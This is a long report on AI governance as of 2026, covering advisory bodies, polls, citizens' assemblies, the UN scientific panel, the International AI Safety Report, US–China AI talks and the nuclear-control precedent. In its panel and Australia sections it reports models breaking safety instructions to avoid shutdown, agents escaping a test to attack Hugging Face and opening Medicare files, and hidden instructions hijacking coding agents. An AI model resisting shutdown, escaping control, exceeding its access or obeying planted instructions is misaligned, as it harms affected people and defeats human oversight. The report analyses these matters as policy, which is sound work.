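The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which opened the meetings of Schmidt's commission to the public, also requires agencies to balance the viewpoints on their advisory committees. It does not cover Congress, so it did not apply to Schumer's forums. The Homeland Security Secretary can also exempt that department's committees from it. Courts have sometimes refused to decide whether a committee is balanced, because the law does not specify which viewpoints count. Agencies can also appoint company employees as "representatives" of an industry, who do not have to file the financial disclosures required of independent experts.

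Disclosure takes little effort and helps outsiders trace political spending. The advocacy group Demand Progress used election filings to build a public tracker of Leading the Future's spending (Common Dreams, *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*). But the network also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. Disclosure would help more if companies had to report the positions they took in meetings as well as the subjects.

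A university researcher who needs a company's chips may avoid questions that the company dislikes. Public funding can give experts another source of money and computing power, but governments can also cut a grant after an unwelcome finding, so several funders are safer than one.

Hiring its own testers is the most direct way for a government to counter the companies' control of information, because officials who can test a model do not have to accept its developer's results. The testers still need access to the model. Developers will also try to hire the best of them, so the government has to pay competitively and may need waiting periods before staff can join a company whose models they tested.

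Testing capacity and independent funding reduce the government's dependence on developers, while balance rules and disclosure mainly limit or expose it. A legislature short of money could start with balance rules and disclosure, but a balanced committee is still easy to mislead if it has to rely on one company's figures.

### What the polls show

Americans who answer polls are consistently wary of AI:

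| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% chose keeping the rules |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
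| CNBC, reported before the 2026 midterms | Registered voters | Should companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules? | 52% pause, 32% continue |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Voters in the midterms | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two thirds said more harm |

The questions are paraphrased, and exact wording matters. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports the CNBC result without a sample size or dates. The poll that Austin cited found more support for a pause, but it covered AI development and data-centre construction together. Some people may want to stop a data centre near their home without having a view on frontier models.

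Polls are also a poor measure of how much an issue matters to voters. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Wiblin ranks AI only about fourth or fifth among the causes of the voter backlash. Both can be true, because a voter can have several major reasons.

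A legislator cannot tell from majority support for "rules" what the rules should contain, who should enforce them or how much people would pay for them. Most respondents answer within seconds, without hearing the arguments against their view.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers select ordinary people to reflect the wider population, give them time to question experts and ask them for recommendations. Smaller versions are often called citizens' juries.

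In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and health researchers in Manchester ran two juries of 18 people each. The organisers chose the jurors for a mix of ages, ethnic backgrounds and levels of education. Over five days, each jury heard from experts and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and deciding which offenders to offer rehabilitation instead of prosecution. The jurors had to weigh a system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions.

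The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in the two medical cases, but thought explanations mattered at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator used these findings in its non-binding 2020 guidance, written with the Alan Turing Institute, which advises organisations to adapt their explanations to the setting.

The People's Panel on AI had a weaker route to officials, because the British government had not commissioned it and did not have to answer it. The campaign group Connected by Data convened the panel of 11 randomly selected people around the Bletchley summit in November 2023. They attended public talks and questioned experts. Their recommendations included a global AI body that included citizens and a British system of governance with citizens at its centre, but Britain has adopted neither proposal.

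Even an officially sponsored assembly can meet too late to influence the rules. Belgium's government convened 60 randomly selected residents in early 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the content of the EU's AI Act in December 2023.

Supporters of such assemblies often say that lay people should set the aims and experts should advise on the means. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a similar division of labour in democracies. The British juries provide some support for this division, since a juror can judge whether a rejected job applicant deserves an explanation without understanding how a model works.

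But experts can narrow the choice of aims by deciding which options to present. The juries had to choose between accuracy and explanation, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that models people can understand are often just as accurate. If she is right, some of the trade-offs were unnecessary. Technical definitions also contain judgements about aims. For example, no laboratory test can show whether OpenAI's definition of severe harm should include persuasion. Lay people may know more than engineers about some of the means. A nurse may have seen colleagues stop checking a machine that is usually right.

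Dividing the work between citizens and experts works better if citizens can also question the options and call their own witnesses. Citizens could then say which harms worry them most and how much delay or cost they would accept to prevent those harms, while experts estimate what each option would achieve. Elected legislators would still have to make the final decision, because voters cannot remove a jury whose choice they reject.

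## International scientific panels and the UN dialogue

A scientific assessment panel reviews existing research for governments, usually without running experiments of its own. It reports where researchers agree, where they disagree and how strong the evidence is, and leaves the choice of policy to governments. This helps it keep the trust of governments that want different policies. Because the panel doesn't recommend policies, its influence cannot be measured by counting the recommendations that governments adopt.

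Two international scientific assessments now cover AI, the International AI Safety Report and the work of a new United Nations panel. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Neither group can order a developer or a government to do anything.

### From an advisory body to a UN panel

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue open to all countries and a global fund for AI. Days later, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised to set up the panel and the dialogue. Diplomats had put both ideas into drafts of the compact before the report came out, so the advisory body was not solely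 responsible for them. In 2026 the fund was still only a proposal from Guterres.

The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both to non-military AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

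During the negotiations, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the scientists. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they wanted a loose channel for guiding the panel and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such channel. The compromise was a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

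More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and he proposed a list of 19 women and 21 men. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. By Oweke's count, four members, a tenth of the panel, work mainly for large American technology companies. Executives had a much larger share of the seats on the US Homeland Security board.

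The United States had let the 2025 resolution pass by consensus, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The United States and Paraguay voted no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it suspected a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 members did not vote.

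The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. This matches President Trump's wider rejection of global AI regulation, but the panel cannot dictate anything. The objection makes more sense as a worry about later steps, since the same resolution asks governments to agree on priorities for AI governance in 2027.

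### What the panel found on frontier AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its preliminary report, which it published on 1 July. Its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

Its main finding on frontier AI is that the models' abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. In one study, the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Tests also go out of date quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

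The panel considers the move from chatbots to agents a turning point, because agents act with little human supervision. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory experiments, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Less than two weeks after the report came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and attacked Hugging Face.

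Attackers can also target agents. They got widely used programming agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code. The same skills also help defenders. Anthropic's model Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

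The best argument for a UN panel is that AI is concentrated in a few countries. According to the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess a frontier model, and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. For them, a free and reasonably independent assessment substitutes for expertise they could not easily buy.

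The panel concluded that safeguards are behind, but it was less certain about what to do. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found little evidence on whether they work, so legislators can't learn from its report which rule would help most. The panel also could not say how much AI raises the risk that a terrorist group creates a pandemic.

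According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs refused to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But the panel did not entirely avoid recommendations. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and called a UN-based platform for talks with developers "one promising option". It may be right about the platform, but it is awkward for a UN panel to favour a UN-based option.

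### Doubts about independence

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel asks the public to take too much on trust. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. It was supposed to document disagreement among scientists, yet it presented a "broad consensus" without explaining who disagreed about what. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the idea.

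They also object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models and then relies on developers' evidence. The panel's account of Mythos supports this objection, since it rests largely on what Anthropic and Mozilla published about their own work. The panel had little choice, because the resolution gives it no right to see unreleased models or internal test results. But it could have marked which findings nobody outside the companies had checked.

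The critics asked whether governments could filter the panel's reports. The United Nations says the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", which partly answers that question.

### Two days in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. By either figure, far more governments took part than in most earlier talks on frontier AI.

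Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD). The meeting could not adopt any red lines, because its only formal outcome was a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The summary records broad support for helping poorer countries build computing power and skills, protecting children and human rights, and cooperating across borders.

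Before the dialogue, governments and other groups disagreed about its purpose. In more than 1,500 written submissions to the organisers, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others, such as companies and civil society groups, put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since a country with few data centres may fear exclusion from AI more than an accident in a Californian laboratory. But a dialogue that concentrates on access could place few constraints on frontier developers. The United States, where most of those developers are based, sent a White House adviser who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

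The dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must first consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027. Before then, the panel plans to publish shorter briefs, including one on whether governance instruments work. Later that year the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to defend both.

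### The International AI Safety Report

The older assessment began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when Britain asked Bengio to lead a review of the science of AI safety. He published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates between the full editions. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. According to Bengio, the United States commented on the 2026 draft but declined to back the final text.

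Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. They found that AI had improved most in mathematics, programming and independent work but still failed at some simple tasks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI in attacks. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Every known safeguard sometimes fails, so Bengio and colleagues describe using several in layers.

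The two reports largely agree on frontier risks, which some experts at a Brookings discussion in July saw as a sign of international convergence. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Bengio helped lead both reports. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly and took from it the "evidence dilemma", the problem that officials who wait for clear evidence of a danger may act too late. Bengio is highly qualified, but he also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, so all three bodies may share his blind spots.

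The reports serve different readers. The Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI and goes into more technical detail, so it is more useful to officials designing tests for frontier models. The UN panel also covers health care, farming, education and minority languages. Its members come from 37 countries, and the governments of many countries that buy AI but do not build it had a vote in choosing them.

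### What line-by-line approval adds

Supporters of both projects often compare them with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN organisations founded in 1988. The IPCC gives governments much more control than either project does.

| | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair and his team; countries nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and other organisations nominate them; an elected bureau chooses |
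| Mandate | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
| Speed | About one edition a year, plus updates | One report a year, plus briefs | Six to seven years for each round of reports |
| Governments' control of the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | No approval | They approve the summary line by line |
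| Main audience | Officials and specialists who deal with frontier AI | All UN members | Governments that negotiate climate agreements |

IPCC scientists write long technical chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then meet with the scientists to approve the summary sentence by sentence. The delegates decide by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence, but the scientists can refuse any wording that contradicts the chapters.

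A government that has approved a sentence in a scientific report finds it harder to dismiss that sentence later as the opinion of foreign academics. Negotiators can then argue about how to respond to the problem rather than whether it exists. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate convention of 1992. But approval does not guarantee support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally welcoming the report.

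Governments can also remove inconvenient facts during approval. In 2014 they cut graphs of emissions by countries' income level from a summary, because some feared the graphs would weaken their position in negotiations. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

The delay would be worse for AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the panel's two rates, it would double about ten times in a six-year cycle, a roughly thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but even with a two-year cycle, the models officials read about would be obsolete.

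Requiring government approval would probably also make the reports less candid. The UN panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models described countries with tighter media control more favourably. At least one government would probably reject that sentence. The United States might object to the figures on concentration or refuse to attend, which would leave the approved text without the support of the country where most frontier developers are based.

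Some checking would still have helped. The UN panel's executive summary says automated laboratories have made materials discovery ten times faster. The chapters claim only a tenfold increase in data, and a laboratory can collect ten times as much data without finding materials ten times faster. A few outside scientists could carefully compare the summary with the chapters in a week or two, and they should catch such a slip.

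Governments can be involved without having a veto. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed that an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, so that readers would see any objection next to the disputed finding. The 2027 consultations could do something similar if governments use them to state which of the panel's findings they accept. Governments would be less committed to the findings than if they had approved them, but the scientists could publish first.

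### Looking for the reports in national rules

Assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can have legal consequences. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied on the range of cuts that the IPCC's 2007 report gave for rich countries. That range came from a technical chapter, not from the summary that governments had approved line by line, so a court can rely on a finding without such approval.

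Neither AI report has an equally clear example of influence. The closest is California's SB 53. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the Brookings discussion said that the law's rules on incident reporting draw on both the Safety Report and the state's own expert report. The speakers were anonymous, and the published summary cites no specific clause. The Safety Report could plausibly have influenced the law indirectly, because the Californian experts cited it. But a California bill vetoed in 2024 would already have required incident reports, months before the first full edition of the Safety Report.

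Participants also said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law, but the categories are broad enough that Chinese drafters could have arrived at them independently. In the EU, Bengio helped write the Code of Practice while leading the Safety Report, and the two texts cover many of the same dangers. The overlap doesn't show that one text was the source of the other, since Bengio worked on both.

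It is too early to judge the UN panel report's influence on legislation, since few legislatures could turn a July report into law by December. Future influence would be easier to trace if legislators identified the finding a clause is based on, as the EU did when it cited its expert group's ethics guidelines in the preamble to the AI Act.

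## Summits, US–China talks and other states

Governments have to negotiate with one another before they jointly commit to act on a danger that a scientific panel has described. Each government first has to settle a national position among ministries with different interests. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's delegation included the science and industry ministries, the economic planners and the internet regulator, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The US delegation came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce Departments.

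Officials from each country draft a text and mark the passages they cannot agree on. Leaders or ministers settle those passages last, often by choosing wording vague enough for everyone to accept. They may sign a joint statement, or each government may publish its own account of the meeting, called a readout. Follow-up depends on whether the text names someone to do the work and sets a deadline.

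A treaty would create legal duties, but an American president can ratify one only if two thirds of the senators voting consent. Leaders at the AI summits have made only political commitments, which need no legislative vote and which a later government can drop.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Main promises | What anyone can check now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Study the risks of frontier AI together | The International AI Safety Report has appeared in two full editions |
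| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, without China; 16 developers signed separate commitments | Governments: work on common risk thresholds. Developers: publish safety frameworks | Whether each developer has a framework, and what it promises |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Very little on frontier AI |
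| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Whether developers publish data on how people use AI and test it in more languages, as several promised |

The summit statements have gained signatories as they have focused less on the dangers of frontier models. At Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and Britain declined to sign partly because it thought the statement did not address national security seriously enough. The New Delhi text a year later required little of its signatories, and both the United States and Britain accepted it.

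Bletchley's most durable results were the Safety Report and Britain's testing institute. Britain could have launched both even if half the other countries had stayed away.

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because they had a deadline. The developers promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make pausing depend partly on its lead over competitors is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the Seoul signatories gave nobody the authority to rule on such a conflict, so the only penalty is criticism.

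### What Washington and Beijing announced

The Geneva talks of 2024 had no second round. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This time trade negotiators took charge. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the negotiators already meet often and have a stable channel, and the talks are likely to lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

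Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said their teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and held a first session on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's visit to the White House that week, both governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and promised another exchange by the end of November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted that exchange as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which would make the promise easy to keep.

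The two governments' accounts already differed in September. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the United States had chosen, and Chinese officials kept calling the talks an AI dialogue. The difference in name is minor, but it shows why one government's account is poor evidence of what the other accepted.

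### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies (APEC). Earlier that day, Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said that its bad elements needed careful management.

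In the Chinese readout, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to write an "action plan" for stable relations, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for it. The United States had not published its own readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

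The more specific claims came from American officials speaking to journalists:

| Who spoke | Where | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 19 November | Fox News | Both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" |
| Trump, 20 November | White House press conference | The two had agreed on some "joint guardrails" |
| Bessent, 20 November | CNBC | Humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously |

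In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) reports all three statements and notes that the White House did not answer a request for more detail before publication. Trump's remarks to Fox are compatible with his speech if he objects to international bodies that could bind the United States but not to a deal between two leaders. He also set a limit on such a deal, rejecting any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

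Bessent's version doesn't specify which military decisions require a person or how much control that person must have. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second, narrower phrase could let a drone choose a truck to attack without human involvement. The word "involved" would also cover a person who has five seconds to approve a list of targets. Xi's sentence about human control, as Global Times reports it, concerns AI in general. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

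An earlier understanding was narrower but firmer. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their readouts, so neither could later deny having said it. The understanding Bessent described was not recorded in this way, and The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) noted that several informal deals between the two countries had collapsed in 2025 because the sides disagreed about the terms.

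### How an incident channel would have to work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese developer's test and shuts down the records system of an American hospital. The developer has to notice and tell the Chinese government. Officials there have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to the United States, and somebody in Washington has to understand the message and find the hospital.

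Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notification and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to cover serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and says news of an incident affecting control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

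The United States still has no federal reporting law for frontier developers, and China has only promised disclosure rules. Either government may also hesitate to send a warning that reveals what its companies' models can do. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

Bessent has more ambitious plans. In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said future talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Keeping dangerous models from terrorists is a promising subject, since neither government gains if terrorists get one.

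US and Chinese defence officials are holding separate talks on crisis communication. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, and the governments want to finish a memorandum on the subject. Either side can close a communication channel during a dispute, when both need it most. China suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but then used it little.

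The AI dialogue has a similar weakness because it is part of the trade talks. The November chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China had already threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

### China's organisation and America's G20

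China also wants a permanent international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it to APEC leaders that autumn as a way to set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials have suggested Shanghai as its seat, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

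The organisation's potential members are clearer than its powers. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Such countries may want models, training and computing power more than inspections. A body built around their needs could spread the benefits of AI, but it would constrain frontier developers only if members gave it rules and the means to check compliance. It would also have to convince outsiders that China does not control it. China's position is ambiguous, since its foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have the central role.

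The next large meeting of leaders is the G20 summit of major economies, due on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a Florida resort owned by Trump's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi have said they will meet there, for the fourth time this year.

AI is on the G20's agenda, but mainly as a source of growth. The American hosts replaced 16 working groups with four and put deregulation first, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Bessent said he wanted a "concentrated group" after the G20 had become "basically the G100", TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* reports. The United States also refused to invite South Africa, a G20 member, to any meeting during the US presidency and invited Poland as a guest, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine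 prioridades globales*. A shorter agenda may help leaders agree, but excluding a critic will make it harder for the hosts to claim that the result represents the world's major economies.

### What states without leading developers can do

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the APEC meeting that the lack of global AI governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks. Countries like Canada have some power over how AI is governed even without such frameworks.

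Other states can close their markets to AI developers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. Italy got these changes using an existing privacy law, even though it had no frontier developer of its own. But its demands were easy to meet. OpenAI could more easily have refused a demand to delay a model worldwide, since Italy is a small part of its market.

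A few countries control something developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands can affect who builds frontier models by granting or refusing export licences. The Netherlands has used this power mostly against China and under American pressure. If it demanded safety conditions from American developers, the US government could retaliate, partly because the machines contain American parts. Countries with cheap energy can attach conditions to new data centres, though developers can often build elsewhere.

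Procurement is probably an easier way for governments to influence developers. A health ministry, for example, can refuse to buy from any developer that will not promise to report security incidents within 24 hours. If 20 countries put the same clause in their contracts, a developer would have a reason to follow it everywhere. Governments can also outvote a powerful state at the UN, as they did when they appointed the scientific panel over American opposition, but such a vote does not bind developers.

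### Australia and the Medicare files

Australia's inquiry into an OpenAI agent that opened files belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, tests these powers after the damage has happened. VOA describes the incident as a breach of a government health data portal. The case involves an American developer and the privacy of Australian patients.

Investigators in Canberra can question the officials who ran the portal and examine its access logs, which should show which files the agent opened and when, and perhaps whether weak security let it in. Evidence of what task the agent was performing, what reasoning it wrote out, and whether OpenAI kept copies of the data is on OpenAI's computers, not in the logs. Australia's parliament can summon witnesses but cannot enforce a summons in California, so an inquiry may have to rely on the company's cooperation.

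OpenAI has reasons to cooperate, since it wants Australian customers and government contracts. Australia's privacy regulator also has a stronger tool in the Privacy Act, which covers foreign companies that do business in the country. The maximum penalty for a serious breach is at least A$50 million and can rise with the company's turnover. Lawyers would still have to argue about whether a company "collects" a patient's data when its agent opens a file that nobody told it to open.

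The EU's AI Office can demand answers about escaped models, as it has done with OpenAI. Australia decided in December 2025 to rely on existing laws instead of passing a separate AI act, so it has no equivalent power designed for frontier models. An inquiry could recommend creating such a power, along with a duty to notify Australian authorities promptly, though either would help more with future incidents than with this one.

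The new US–China channel would not have helped Australia. Under that arrangement, the United States and China would warn each other about dangerous agents from their own countries, but a third country could remain under attack without hearing from either.

### Small groups and universal forums

The best reason to start with a few powerful states is that they control the technology. A rule that the United States and China both enforced would cover most of the models that could cause a catastrophe. Two governments can also agree faster than the UN's 193 members. Trump and Xi went from agreeing to a dialogue to announcing an incident channel in four months, whereas the UN took more than two years to get from an advisory body to an appointed panel. However, this comparison overstates the small group's advantage, because the panel has published a report and the channel has not yet been shown to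 work.

Small groups can also choose members who already agree. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Australia, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China's absence made agreement easier, but it also means the declaration cannot make Chinese models safer. The Netherlands, home to the most important supplier of chip equipment, did not sign either.

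Universal forums give a voice to people who bear the risks without sharing in the decisions. Powerful states negotiating alone may also agree on too little. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, as quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. If he was right about China, the two governments that could most easily restrain developers agreed not to, and nobody else had a say. But those two governments can also refuse to join a universal forum or weaken its text, and the signatures of a hundred countries without frontier developers will not replace theirs.

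It would probably work best for a small group to write a technical arrangement first and then let others join. The United States and China could, for example, agree to warn any country where an escaped AI agent does damage. Warning Australia would require little of them, and it would make the warning channel useful to countries that had no part in designing it.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, are sceptical of plans for a powerful new institution. States compete over AI and do not want to accept limits that might help a rival, and the international institutions through which they would have to cooperate already work badly. The researchers therefore prefer to strengthen the existing weak, overlapping bodies by improving coordination between them and giving them more capacity.

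The events of 2026 support their first point, though the incident channel suggests that rivals can still cooperate on a narrow danger they share. Their remedy would give Australia better testers and faster warnings from other countries' institutes, but not the power to make OpenAI hand over the agent's records.

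## How nuclear technology came under political control

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run every dangerous nuclear activity worldwide. The Soviet Union refused, and governments later set up weaker controls through an inspection agency in 1957 and a non-proliferation treaty in 1968. During this period American politicians also decided who would control the atomic bomb at home and whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Scientists advised on nearly all of these decisions, with very uneven results.

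A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reactors produce plutonium as they run, and the plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry therefore has much of what it needs for a bomb.

### Taking the bomb from the Army, 1945–1946

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Near the end of the war, a government advisory group drafted a law for peacetime, and Congress took it up in October 1945 as the May–Johnson bill. The bill would have put all atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. According to a history by the American Physical Society, people who broke its secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

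The scientists disagreed about the bill, largely by rank. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, testified in favour, as did the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. Many of their colleagues in the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected because they expected the Army to keep control of research, and they wanted to exchange results freely again now that the war was over.

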